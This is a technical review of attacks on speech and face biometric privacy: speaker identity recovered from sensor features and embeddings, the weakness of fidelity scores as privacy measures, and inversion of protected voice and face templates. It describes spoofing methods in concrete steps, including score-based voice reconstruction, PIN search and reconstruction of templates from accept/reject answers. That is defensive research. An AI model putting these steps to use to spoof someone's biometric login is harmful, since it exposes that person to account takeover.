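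Converting the features to audio caused some of the lost similarity. When the researchers compared the attack's output with audio made from the true features, instead of with the original recording, average similarity for mel spectrograms rose from 0.44 to 0.73 and acceptance rose to 99.25%. An attacker with a better vocoder might therefore recover more of the voice from the same gradients. For MFCCs, acceptance rose only to 16%.

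### Features that lose the words but keep the speaker

The sensor in *From Sound to Occupancy* detects typing, coughs, page turns and other signs that an office is in use. It sends a short description of each second of sound instead of audio. The researchers tested several descriptions on recordings of audiobook readers whose voices were not used to train the sensor's network.

To recover the words, they trained a decoder on 40 readers, used it to rebuild spectrograms of 200 utterances by 40 other readers, and ran the resulting audio through the recogniser Whisper. To identify the speaker, they trained a classifier directly on the descriptions, without reconstruction. They trained it on 1,319 labelled utterances by the 40 targets, about 33 each, and tested it on 1,301 others. In a third attack, they trained a classifier to predict the sex of readers who were not in its training data.

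| What the sensor sends | Numbers per second | Words recovered | STOI | Speaker identified | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel frames | 6,400 | 94.3% | 0.96 | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Mean and standard deviation of each mel band | 128 | 0.8% | 0.39 | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| Amplitude envelope | 80 | 0.9% | 0.44 | 22.4% | 55.8% |
| Output of a small trained encoder | 32 | 0.9% | 0.39 | 76.8% | 81.9% |
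| Guessing | | | | 2.5% | 53.0% |

The word attack works when the information is there. Whisper recovered 94.3% of the words from audio rebuilt from the log-mel frames and 94.5% from the original recordings. With one set of band statistics per second, it recovered only 0.8%, and some of those may be chance matches on common words such as "the". The classifier still identified the right reader 97.8% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points less often than with the full frames.

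Audio rebuilt from the amplitude envelope has a higher STOI than audio rebuilt from the band statistics (0.44 against 0.39), but the classifier identifies its speaker less than a quarter as often. The sensor makes the envelope by removing the sign of each audio sample and keeping every hundredth value. The study reports no MSE or PSNR, so the comparison shows only that speaker recovery disagrees with STOI, which measures intelligibility rather than pure fidelity.

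The reversal probably arises because STOI compares the rise and fall of energy. Eighty readings a second preserve some of that timing but mix all frequencies together, so they retain little of the resonances that give a voice its timbre. The band statistics discard all timing within a second but keep the average spectrum. The researchers also point out that pitch range and timbre stay fairly stable during an utterance and so survive averaging, unlike the rapid changes that distinguish words.

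Recording conditions may have helped identify some of the speakers. The researchers split each reader's utterances alternately between training and testing, so neighbouring passages from one audiobook chapter, recorded with the same microphone in the same room, probably ended up in both halves. When they subtracted an estimate of the background noise from each band, identification fell from 97.8% to 94.2% for the band statistics and from 76.8% to 68.6% for the encoder. Removing traces of the room may explain part of that fall, but the subtraction also changes the description of the voice.

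The speech was clean and recorded close to the microphone, and the attacker knew all the possible speakers and had labelled recordings of each one. A sensor on an office ceiling would pick up more noise and echo, which should make identification harder. But the researchers trained all the attackers themselves, and a stronger attacker could recover more of the words or the voice.

### Converting accuracy into bits

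An identification rate gives a lower limit on the amount of information that a representation Z contains about the speaker S. Suppose a classifier chooses from N equally likely people and is wrong in a fraction e of cases. Someone who sees its answer needs at most h(e) bits to learn whether it is right, where

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the answer is wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) further bits settle which of the other people was speaking. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the answer is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1). The classifier cannot add information about the speaker, so the representation must contain at least the rest:

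I(S; Z) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

This result is known as Fano's inequality. With 40 people, complete identification takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. The classifier that used the band statistics was wrong 2.2% of the time, which gives

5.32 − 0.15 − 0.12 = 5.05 bits

For the amplitude envelope, the error rate was 77.6%, which gives

5.32 − 0.77 − 4.10 = 0.45 bits

These amounts are for a whole utterance, because the classifier used every vector in it to identify the reader. The band statistics contain at least 95% of the information needed to tell the 40 readers apart, even though the decoder recovered less than 1% of their words.

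The limit for the envelope is much less informative, since the true amount could lie anywhere from 0.45 to 5.32 bits. A better classifier might be right more often, and this classifier's wrong answers may contain information that the formula ignores, for example if the classifier usually confuses a reader with two or three others who sound similar. A designer therefore cannot cite 0.45 bits as the most that the envelope reveals.

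### Removing the speaker on purpose

The researchers behind *From Sound to Occupancy* then tried to remove the speaker's identity from the encoder's output while still detecting sounds made by people. One method was adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, learns to name the speaker from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to minimise

L(sounds) − λ · L(speaker)

where L(sounds) is the error in detecting sounds and L(speaker) is the adversary's error. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the size of the reward. The researchers also tried cutting the output from 32 numbers per second to 8. In a third approach, the sensor sent only its estimated probabilities for 16 classes of sound, such as coughs, keyboards and speech.

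In the table, every version subtracts the background noise, and adversarial training uses λ = 3. Detection is the probability that a randomly chosen second with a human sound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen second without one, measured on recordings from real offices. Random scores would give 0.5.

| What the sensor sends each second | Speaker identified | Sex identified | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
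| 32 numbers | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.869 |
| 32 numbers, adversarial training | 55.3% | 60.1% | 0.874 |
| 8 numbers | 46.6% | 66.7% | 0.859 |
| 8 numbers, adversarial training | 33.6% | 85.5% | 0.740 |
| 16 class probabilities | 47.1% | 65.4% | 0.869 |
| 16 class probabilities, adversarial training | 37.5% | 60.3% | 0.874 |

The word-recovery attack recovered at most 0.7% of the words from any of these versions, so it cannot distinguish them. STOI stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 while speaker identification fell by half.

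Shrinking the output to 8 numbers reduced identification more than adversarial training did with 32 numbers, and made detection only slightly worse. Sending class probabilities combined with adversarial training gave the lowest identification rate without harming detection, because the server needs only those probabilities to detect human sounds. However, the server then cannot learn to recognise a new kind of sound unless every device is updated. Even in this version, the classifier was right 15 times as often as a random guess, so by Fano's inequality the output carried at least 1.06 bits of information about the speaker.

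With 8 numbers, adversarial training made individual speakers harder to identify but made their sex easier to infer, raising accuracy from 66.7% to 85.5%. These results are compatible because sex alone does little to identify a speaker. Among 20 women and 20 men, an attacker who knew only each speaker's sex would name the right person 5% of the time. An encoder can therefore hide most differences between individuals and still expose their sex completely, especially when training does not reward the adversary for detecting sex. A system meant to hide both identity and sex needs a separate test for each.

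The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference between two rows may be due to chance in training. Their adversary was also simpler than the classifier that later attacked the output. The adversary received a summary of the utterance, while the classifier received the whole sequence, so a better-matched adversary might have removed more speaker information.

### Speaker leakage from sound-recognition networks

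Many audio products use a ready-made network instead of training their own encoder. Chhaglani (2027), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, examined four such networks: the audio-text network CLAP and the sound recognisers PANNs, AST and YAMNet. The test used 100 two-second clips from five speakers. Chhaglani trained a simple linear classifier on one labelled clip from each speaker, then tested whether it could identify the speakers of other clips.

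| Network | Numbers in the embedding | Speaker identified (guessing: 20%) | Mean correlation with a speaker embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 512 | 72% | 0.733 |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 52% | 0.671 |
| AST | 768 | 51% | 0.647 |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 43% | 0.646 |

The attack involves no reconstruction, so it can succeed on embeddings from which nobody has rebuilt recognisable speech. CLAP has the highest identification rate of the four embeddings, even though Glytsos and McFee could rarely match music rebuilt from its vectors to the right source. Poor reconstruction of music therefore doesn't show that an embedding protects speakers' identities. CLAP's embedding is also the smallest of the four. Shrinking an embedding may help within one design, as it did for the occupancy sensor, but size is a poor guide to privacy when comparing networks built for different purposes.

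The last column is an attempt to measure leakage without training an attacker. Chhaglani reduced each sound embedding and the matching ECAPA-TDNN speaker embedding to ten dimensions, then looked for combinations of those dimensions that vary together. The ranking matches the attack's, with CLAP at the top and YAMNet at the bottom. However, this kind of search also finds patterns in noise. With 100 clips and ten dimensions on each side, the largest correlation between unrelated vectors could easily reach 0.5, so the absolute values probably overstate the leakage.

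Five people are too few to rank the networks, and the difference between PANNs and AST is well within the variation between repeated runs. The evidence on speaker sex is even weaker. A classifier identified the speakers' sex from CLAP without error, but the same five people could appear in both training and test clips, so it may only have learned to recognize each person.

Fano's inequality also helps to compare tests with different numbers of speakers. The 72% for CLAP is close to the 76.8% for the occupancy encoder, but the CLAP test had five speakers and the other had 40. If the speakers in each test are equally likely, these results imply at least 0.91 bits of information about the speaker's identity for CLAP and at least 3.31 bits for the occupancy encoder. Part of that gap comes from the number of speakers, since a test with five can never yield more than 2.32 bits.

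### When a defence protects only the words

Some systems try to hide what people say but need the sound of the voice for their task. *SafeEar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that detects fake speech. A phone splits a call into semantic tokens, which represent the words, and acoustic tokens, which represent details such as timbre and rhythm. It compresses the acoustic tokens, shuffles them within each second, and sends only those to an outside service, which decides whether the voice is real or synthetic.

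The tests of word recovery are thorough and cover three attackers. One trains speech recognisers on the shuffled tokens. Another turns the tokens back into audio and gives it to commercial recognisers and human listeners. A third also knows the original order of the tokens. In a listening test with 68 people, the human word error rate for English rose from 24.5% on original recordings to 98.3% on audio from shuffled tokens. With the order restored, it was still 96.4%. According to the paper's abstract, all word error rates exceed 93.93%, but the results include one of 90.89%, for a Chinese recogniser, which is still far too high for anyone to follow a conversation.

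The threat model does not include an attacker who wants to identify the speaker. Li and colleagues deliberately keep timbre and rhythm because fake speech imitates these features and the detector looks for flaws in the imitation, but the same features help identify people. A later journal version of the work, *Critical Information Only*, also claims to protect the content of speech, so neither paper claims to protect the speaker's identity.

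Shuffling adds little protection against an attacker who wants only the voice. Li and colleagues calculate that 50 tokens can appear in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, which makes guessing the right one hopeless. But if a₁ to a₅₀ are the vectors for one second and π is any reordering of them, then

(1/50) Σₜ a_π(t) = (1/50) Σₜ aₜ

An attacker who averages the vectors gets the same result whatever order they are in. The occupancy study shows how much such summaries can reveal, though SafeEar's compression step may remove some of the speaker's identity before the shuffle.

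A low fidelity score can hide the risk that a speaker is still identifiable. Audio rebuilt from SafeEar's tokens had an intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.002, compared with 0.87 for ordinary compressed speech. But shuffling the tokens can lower STOI on its own, because it destroys the alignment in time without changing the voice. Testing the speaker's privacy would require training a speaker classifier on the shuffled acoustic tokens.

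### What happens with faces

Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) compared fidelity scores with human judgement in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. They attacked 14 image-classification models on each of five image datasets and asked five people to judge each reconstruction. For the face dataset, CelebA, the judges saw an original and a reconstruction and decided whether both showed the same person. The researchers included mismatched pairs to discourage the judges from automatically saying yes. They then ranked the models by the share of reconstructions that people recognised, and again by average PSNR, MSE and other scores.

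Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Fourteen models form 91 pairs. On faces, the rankings by PSNR and by human judges agree on 71 pairs and disagree on 20, so τ is 51/91, or 0.56. This was PSNR's highest τ on the five collections, and its lowest was 0.35, on dog breeds. PSNR therefore ranks models better than chance, but someone who used it to choose the safer of two face models would choose wrongly about one time in five.

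Sun and colleagues also ranked the models by how often a classifier correctly labelled their reconstructions, which is closer to a speaker test. The pictures showed everyday objects and animals. Rankings from a classifier with 82% accuracy on ordinary pictures agreed with human judgements better than PSNR did, with a τ of 0.70 against 0.47. A classifier with 65% accuracy reached only 0.50. The quality of a recognition test evidently depends on the recogniser, which is another reason to try several.

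A recogniser can also make the opposite error. Wen and colleagues show images from an early reconstruction attack that look like random noise, yet a classifier assigned them to the intended class with more than 90% confidence. Audio that sounds like static might likewise pass one verifier without reproducing the person's voice.

The same benchmark contains an example of PSNR favouring blur. With 20,000 face images in the training set, Revealer, an attack that uses a generative network, had an average PSNR of 10.7 dB, while Inv-Alignment, which trains a decoder, reached 14.3 dB. Yet Wen and colleagues judged by eye that Revealer was among the three best attacks. They did not test whether its faces belonged to the right people, so the example shows only that PSNR can conflict with realism.

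Guo and Du (2026) did test identity in *FaceLinkGen*. In their example, two photographs of the same person have a PSNR of 10.4 dB and a face similarity of 0.586, while a photograph and a copy altered to hide the person's identity have a PSNR of 26.8 dB and a similarity of 0.008. PSNR is more than 16 dB higher for the second pair, even though its faces match far less well. One example shows that the two scores can disagree widely, but not how often they do.

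Guo and Du's main experiment tested three systems, PartialFace, MinusFace and FracFace, that change the frequency content of a photograph so that a server can match people without receiving recognisable images of their faces. Attacks that tried to recover the original pixels produced blurred faces, and one that used a face generator produced the wrong person's face. Guo and Du instead ran public photographs through each system and trained a network to convert the protected templates into ordinary face embeddings, maximising the cosine similarity between its output and the embedding of the unprotected photograph. Training took less than two hours on one graphics card.

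The resulting embeddings identified people almost as well as those from real photographs. Guo and Du used each protected template to search for a different, unprotected photograph of the same person in a set of 2,115 images. The right person came first in 81% to 86% of searches, compared with 88% when both photographs were unprotected. They also used the embeddings to generate new faces. A commercial face verifier accepted at least 90% of these faces as the original person at a false-acceptance rate of one in 100,000. The searches are better evidence of recovered identity because they used different photographs of the same person, whereas the verifier compared each generated face with its source photograph.

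The choice of verifier again made a large difference. In a harder version of the attack, Guo and Du trained their network without access to any of the three systems, using photographs with the coarse shading filtered out. One commercial verifier accepted at least one of five generated faces for about 95% of people, while Amazon's did so for 45% to 57%. They suspect Amazon's verifier is stricter or more sensitive to generated images.

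### What carries over to speech

The reason for the disagreement also applies to voices. Two recordings of one person differ in words and timing, much as two photographs differ in pose and lighting. A score that compares them sample by sample or pixel by pixel counts all those differences, while a recogniser is trained to ignore them. An attacker can also adapt FaceLinkGen directly to speech by training a network to turn protected speech features into ordinary speaker embeddings. A speech generator that accepts such embeddings could then produce new sentences in the recovered voice.

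The success rates do not carry over to keyword spotters or occupancy sensors. The three face systems have to preserve identity because they are built to let a server recognise people, and a stolen voice template preserves it for much the same reason. Keyword spotters and occupancy sensors do not need to identify the speaker, so their designers can try to remove that information. The fall from 76.8% to 37.5% in the occupancy study shows that they can remove some of it.

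PSNR may be even less useful for speaker identity than it is for faces. Pictures in face datasets are usually cropped and aligned, with the eyes in roughly the same place, so comparing pixels retains some information about the shape of a face. Recordings of two different sentences have no such alignment. Waveform scores also depend on phase, a problem that ordinary photographs don't have. A long recording also lets an attacker combine evidence over many seconds, whereas each face template in these experiments came from one picture.

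The human judgements are harder to apply to speech. People in the face experiments compared two pictures side by side, but a listener has to remember one voice while hearing another, and may be distracted by the words or by metallic noise. Someone who knows the speaker well may do much better than a stranger. Researchers would need to repeat a study like that of Sun and colleagues with rebuilt speech to find out how closely MSE or PSNR tracks whether listeners recognise the speaker.

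### The case for fidelity scores

Fidelity scores are quick to compute, need no labelled speakers and are easy to compare. Two laboratories that use the same recordings, scale and peak will calculate the same PSNR for the same output, but they may report quite different acceptance rates if each chooses its own verifier and threshold.

Fidelity scores also suit cases where the recording itself must stay private. A studio protecting an unreleased song cares how closely an attacker's copy matches the master, and the singer's identity may already be public. Even in these cases, the phase problem makes a spectrogram score more reliable than a waveform score.

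Fidelity scores can also show where an attack goes wrong. In the gradient study, the attack recovered the mel features almost exactly, so the search had clearly succeeded. For MFCCs, the feature MSE was 5,702 (a root-mean-square error of about 76), which suggests that the search was the weak step. A speaker test alone would have shown only that the verifier rejected the result.

A very good fidelity score is much more informative than a poor one. A perfect copy contains everything the original reveals, including the voice. A poor score leaves open whether the copy preserves identity, as the band statistics of the occupancy sensor and the templates of the three face systems show. No universal PSNR threshold guarantees that a copy preserves identity, because the altered face at 26.8 dB did not preserve it, and tiny disturbances can mislead a speaker verifier even when a person hears the same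 voice.

Different scores also tend to agree less when reconstructions are poor. Wen and colleagues found this when they compared PSNR, MSE and a measure of structural similarity with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares whole collections of images by their general appearance. In one case, FID ranked an attack whose pictures often contained little recognisable detail above another whose pictures clearly showed faces, while PSNR more sensibly ranked them the other way round. None of these scores measures identity, so agreement between them cannot replace a speaker test. Agreement is also least helpful for poor reconstructions, which designers usually cite when they claim that a system resists reconstruction.

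## Recovering a voice from stored templates and match scores

Someone who steals a voice template may only want to get into the customer's account. For that, they need speech that the system accepts as the customer's, even if the customer never said those words. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) defines a template reconstruction attack as one that uses a template to rebuild the data it came from, but an attacker can get into the account without closely rebuilding that data.

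MSE and PSNR against the enrolment recording therefore don't measure whether the attack succeeds. In the earlier waveform example, any unrelated recording of the right loudness had a PSNR of about 20 dB, whoever was speaking. Synthetic speech would score about the same whether or not it opened the account.

### Acceptance by the system, by other systems and by people

A reconstruction attack succeeds when the attacked system, another verifier or a human listener accepts the reconstructed voice as the target's. Each kind of success needs its own test. Comparing the reconstruction with the stored template measures the risk of a break-in, while using other verifiers and other recordings of the target tests whether the attack recovered the voice itself. Listening tests matter if the attacker also has to convince a person, such as a bank clerk or a relative.

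How the attacker delivers the speech also matters. In *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates*, Otroshi Shahreza (2024) tested reconstructed faces both by feeding the images directly into the system, bypassing the camera, and by presenting them to the camera. Similarly, an attacker can send reconstructed speech as a digital file or play it through a loudspeaker. Playback adds the sound of the loudspeaker and the room.

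### Early attacks on speaker recognisers

*Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no template, because the weights of a network trained to identify speakers from a fixed list contain information about each speaker. With full access to the weights, the attacker starts from noise or another simple signal and adjusts it to maximise the probability that the network assigns to the target speaker.

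The network reads audio in 200-millisecond windows. When the researchers inverted each window separately, the network assigned at most 54.76% of the results to the right speaker. Their "sliding" version moved forward about 30 milliseconds at a time, so most of each new window was audio they had already inverted. With this version, the network assigned up to 90.48% of the results to the right speaker.

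The output did not necessarily sound like speech. In a second experiment, Pizzi and colleagues rebuilt the network's internal speaker vectors instead of audio. The network classified all of these correctly, but even in the best case their average distance from the speaker's real vectors was 0.84, compared with 0.19 between real recordings of one speaker. The classifier chooses from a closed list, so it can assign a signal to a speaker even when the signal is not close to anyone on the list. The researchers also fed their results to a voice-cloning system, but judging by their own informal listening, the cloned speech did not fully fool a person.

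Other attacks start from a stolen embedding. *Spoofing Speaker Verification With Voice Style Transfer And Reconstruction Loss* passes the embedding to a modified version of the voice converter AutoVC, which produces a mel spectrogram. *Voxstructor* (2021) trains a small network to translate the target system's embeddings into the kind that an existing speech synthesiser, SV2TTS, accepts. The Voxstructor attack needs at least 100,000 queries that each return a complete embedding, which a deployed system would rarely reveal.

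Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, tested how well such synthesisers preserve a voice. They computed the embedding of a real recording, used the synthesiser to generate a fixed sentence from that embedding, and compared the embedding of the generated speech with the original.

| Synthesiser | Real recordings, same speaker | Real recordings, different speakers | Synthetic speech and its source |
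|---|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Voxstructor | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| YourTTS | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Each row uses a different embedding network, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Voxstructor's output was barely closer to the source than a stranger's voice. But Hwang and colleagues had no official code for Voxstructor and trained the translating network themselves, so the original may have worked better.

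### Working out a voice from 50 scores

In the attack that Hwang and colleagues propose, the attacker submits recordings under the victim's name and sees the similarity scores. The attacker doesn't need a stolen template or a recording of the victim. Some commercial services return scores by design. An app that displays only "yes" or "no" may still receive the score from its server, and if the comparison runs on the attacker's own phone, the attacker can read the score from memory.

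The attack depends on what the researchers call a feature-aligned inverse model, a synthesiser that turns an embedding into speech with nearly the same embedding. They made one by retraining YourTTS on public recordings. It always spoke the same text, so the recordings needed no transcripts and only the voice varied. If eᵢ is the embedding of real recording i and ẽᵢ that of its synthetic version, the training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

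L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − eᵢ · ẽᵢ)

L₂ = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ · eⱼ − ẽᵢ · ẽⱼ|

L₁ is small when each synthetic voice matches its source, and L₂ is small when the synthetic voices resemble one another as much as the real ones do. With L₁ alone, the average similarity to the source, measured by the attacker's own network, rose from 0.40 to 0.90. Adding L₂ lowered that similarity to 0.84 but made the attack work better on every other system. Against one target, it raised the success rate of the 50-score attack from 71% to 92%.

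To work out the victim's embedding x, the attacker submits 50 recordings whose embeddings a₁ to a₅₀ are nearly at right angles to one another. If the attacker's network scores pairs of recordings much as the target system does, each returned score sᵢ gives an approximate equation:

aᵢ · x ≈ sᵢ

Least squares then gives a rough estimate of x, which the inverse model turns into speech. The estimate's cosine similarity to the true embedding was only about 0.31, partly because the attacker's scores differed from the target's by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the inverse model corrects some of the error, because it was trained on genuine embeddings and tends to turn a noisy one into a realistic voice, but they have no full explanation. The acceptance thresholds are also fairly low. If the published distances are one minus the cosine, the first target system accepts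 any cosine similarity above about 0.34 at its looser setting.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with 50 scores. The looser threshold gives the equal error rate. The stricter one is meant for a setting where only 1% of attempts are genuine. The table also includes YourTTS without retraining for comparison.

| Target system | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Ordinary YourTTS, looser threshold |
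|---|---|---|---|
| Redim-S | 91.65% | 59.83% | 15.99% |
| Redim-M | 85.47% | 44.33% | 11.62% |
| SimAMResNet34 | 76.23% | 34.54% | 10.58% |
| SimAMResNet100 | 62.23% | 19.86% | 7.99% |
| TitaNet-L | 68.46% | 17.03% | 0.28% |

The stricter threshold cut the attack's success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points, the largest measured effect of any defence in the study, but it also turns away more genuine customers. The test recordings came from only 40 people. Success meant matching the victim's enrolled recording, not one from another day.

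An attacker with 50 attempts could also submit strangers' recordings and hope that one passes. If the false-acceptance rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. Any attack that uses many attempts should be compared with this baseline.

More queries make the attack much stronger. In an adaptive version, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the inverse model's input and follows those that raise the score. This version succeeded for all 100 test recordings on all five systems, after an average of 200 to 500 queries at the looser threshold and 500 to 1,000 at the stricter one. A similar search over raw audio also always succeeded but needed about 3,800 to 19,300 queries.

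The researchers repeated the work with Chinese speech and two Chinese systems. The 50-score attack succeeded 71% and 88% of the time at the looser threshold but only 4% and 17% at the stricter one.

Hwang and colleagues tested one synthetic-speech detector as a defence, and it caught little of the attack's speech. It flagged 12.55% of that speech, compared with 55.90% of ordinary YourTTS speech and 8.05% of genuine recordings. If detection and acceptance by the verifier are independent, this detector would lower the attack's best success rate from 92% to about 80%. Hwang and colleagues suspect that retraining removed the artefacts the detector had learned to recognise. They call the experiment a small probe and suggest using such speech to train better detectors. The results do not show that the voice would convince someone who knows the victim.

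### Cancelable templates

A common defence against stolen templates is to store only a transformed version of each template. The output of a cancelable transform depends on a key, so after a leak the operator can issue a new key and enrol the customer again.

BioHashing, a well-known example, uses the key to generate random directions and stores one bit for each, which is 1 if the embedding's dot product with that direction is positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose the key gives the directions (1, 1, −1), (1, −2, −1) and (1, 0, 1). The dot products with Ana's template (2, 1, 2) from the earlier example are 1, −2 and 4, so the system stores 101. Her later recording (1, 2, 2) also gives 101, while Ben's (2, −2, 1) gives 011.

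Three bits are too few for anyone to recover Ana's exact template, but a thief who also has the key can easily find a vector that gives 101. One such vector, (0, 2, 1), would pass the protected system. Its cosine with Ana's template is 0.596, so it would narrowly fail at the unprotected bank, where the threshold was 0.6. A claim that a template is irreversible should therefore specify whether the attacker has the key, and whether recovery means finding the exact embedding or any embedding that passes.

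### What PolyProtect's irreversibility assumes

PolyProtect, a method designed for faces, shows how much depends on those details. It turns each group of five embedding values, v₁ to v₅, into one protected value:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅

The coefficients c and exponents e are the person's key. If the groups do not overlap, the transform turns an embedding of 512 values into 103 protected values. An attacker who knows the key then has 103 equations in 512 unknowns, which infinitely many embeddings satisfy, so the transform is irreversible in that sense.

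Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, tested whether an attacker who knows the method and the keys could use a stolen template to find an embedding that matches the original. They used a numerical solver to find an embedding whose protected version pointed in nearly the same direction as the stolen template. With random keys and no overlap, 68.5% to 96.3% of the results matched the original embedding, at a threshold that falsely matches 0.1% of pairs of different people. An earlier analysis used a solver that minimised Euclidean distance, which made the templates look harder to invert.

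The researchers then changed how the system picks keys. The system now generates a key, attacks the resulting template, and tries another key if the attack succeeds even at a very lenient threshold. The table gives results for one face network with groups that share three of their five values, the setting the researchers recommend. All figures use the 0.1% threshold.

| Face collection | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Genuine pairs rejected, random keys | Genuine pairs rejected, selected keys |
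|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| SOTERIA | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| iCarB-Face | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

Selecting a key took about half an hour per person on Multi-PIE, after an average of 442 failed attempts. The improvement is large, but the selection procedure and the final test used the same solver, so the low inversion rates apply mainly to that attack. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues describe their attacker only as the strongest found so far. Someone with the key could also apply the protection to public photographs and train a network on the resulting pairs, much as FaceLinkGen did against other face systems. The formula would also work on a speaker embedding, but these inversion rates were measured only on faces.

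### ChaRVoC's proof and its PIN

Vo-Hoang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *ChaRVoC*, designed a cancelable system for voice. A customer enrols with a voice sample and a secret key such as a PIN. The system rounds each value of the speaker embedding and writes it in binary using a Gray code, in which neighbouring whole numbers differ by one bit. It then combines this voice code T(v) with a hash of the key, H(k):

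t = H(k) ⊕ T(v)

The symbol ⊕ means that the system flips the bits of the voice code wherever the hash has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the code. At login, the customer enters the PIN, which the system uses to recover the enrolled voice code. The system then compares that code with the new one.

The proof of irreversibility rests on the rounding. Different values can round to the same whole number, so nobody can recover the exact embedding, and Vo-Hoang and colleagues conclude that finding the original voice sample is computationally infeasible. But an attacker needs only a close match, and rounding preserves one. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and 512 values, rounded to two decimal places. Each value changes by at most 0.005, so the whole vector moves by at most

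0.005 × √512 = 0.113

and its cosine with the original is at least √(1 − 0.113²), or 0.99. Much coarser rounding would also make it harder for the system to recognise its own customers.

The protection therefore comes from the key. If the key is a six-digit PIN hashed with an ordinary fast function, a thief can try all million possibilities in seconds. The right PIN should stand out because it yields a plausible embedding, while the others yield random-looking bits. A long random key would prevent this search, but few customers could memorise one.

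Reusing a PIN creates another weakness, which follows from an equation in the paper. If one customer has templates t₁ and t₂ under the same key, the hashes cancel:

t₁ ⊕ t₂ = T(v₁) ⊕ T(v₂)

A thief with both templates can link the two accounts without knowing the PIN, by counting how many bits of the voice codes differ. The paper's unlinkability test used different keys. The system also exposes the voice code to its own server at every login, much like the encrypted templates that ISO/IEC 24745 excludes from its definition of a protected reference.

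The published experiments measure recognition, speed and unlinkability but include no inversion attack. The equal error rate was 2.9% on celebrity interviews and 11.4% on noisy recordings.

ChaRVoC also asks the customer to read out random digits, and checks them with a speech recogniser. This should stop an attacker who has only an old recording, but it may not stop one with a synthesiser that can read any text in the customer's voice. Vo-Hoang and colleagues did not test such a synthesiser, and Hwang and colleagues did not test their attack against liveness checks, so the effect of these checks on inverted voices has not been measured.

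### Encrypted templates still give answers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can compare an encrypted template with an encrypted login attempt and produce an encrypted score, which only the holder of the decryption key can read. A stolen database is useless without that key. Otroshi Shahreza also proposes applying a cancelable transform to templates before encrypting them, which takes less computation than encryption alone, and says the method can be used for voice.

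Encrypting a stored template does not change the match score, which still depends on the template. Scaled to length 1, Ana's template is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Suppose an attacker can submit vectors directly and see the cosine score. Submitting (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) returns 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, so the attacker learns all three numbers without breaking the encryption. In general, recovering a template of d numbers this way takes d linearly independent queries.

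Newer encrypted systems return only acceptance or rejection. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, show that this is enough to recover a face template. If the system accepts every vector within a fixed distance of the template f, the accepted vectors fill a sphere with f at its centre. The attack finds the centre in three stages:

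1. Submit other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one. At a false-match rate of 1%, this takes about 100 attempts.
2. From that accepted vector, pick a random direction and a point far enough along it to be outside the sphere. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. After 20 tests, the attacker knows a boundary point very precisely.
3. Repeat the search in 513 directions for a template of 512 numbers, then solve for the centre.

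The last stage is simple because all the boundary points are equally far from f. For any two of them, qᵢ and qⱼ, setting the squared distances equal gives

2(qᵢ − qⱼ) · f = ‖qᵢ‖² − ‖qⱼ‖²

This is a linear equation in the template f, and 512 independent equations determine f. The attack takes about 100 + 20 × 513 = 10,360 attempts in total, or 11,260 at a false-match rate of 0.1%. The recovered templates were almost exact.

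Rahimi and colleagues then used an image generator to turn the templates of 300 people into faces. The table shows how often a system accepted these faces at a false-match rate of 0.1%. The templates came from two networks, ArcFace and FaceNet. In the last two rows, the faces were checked with the network that had not produced the templates.

| Compared with | Judged by | From ArcFace templates | From FaceNet templates |
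|---|---|---|---|
| The enrolled photograph | The same network | 99% | 100% |
| Another photograph | The same network | 77.3% | 95% |
| The enrolled photograph | The other network | 69% | 48.6% |
| Another photograph | The other network | 55% | 33.6% |

The rates in the last row, which is the strictest test of recovered identity, are much lower than those in the first row, even though the templates were nearly perfect.

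Knowing what real templates look like reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, chose their queries along the directions in which faces vary most and recovered a near-perfect template from about 50 scores. For systems that return only a decision, they used a face-generating diffusion model to rule out unrealistic solutions, which cut the number of attempts from more than 10,000 to about 2,000. They also extended the decision-only attack to systems that use cosine similarity, as most speaker verifiers do.

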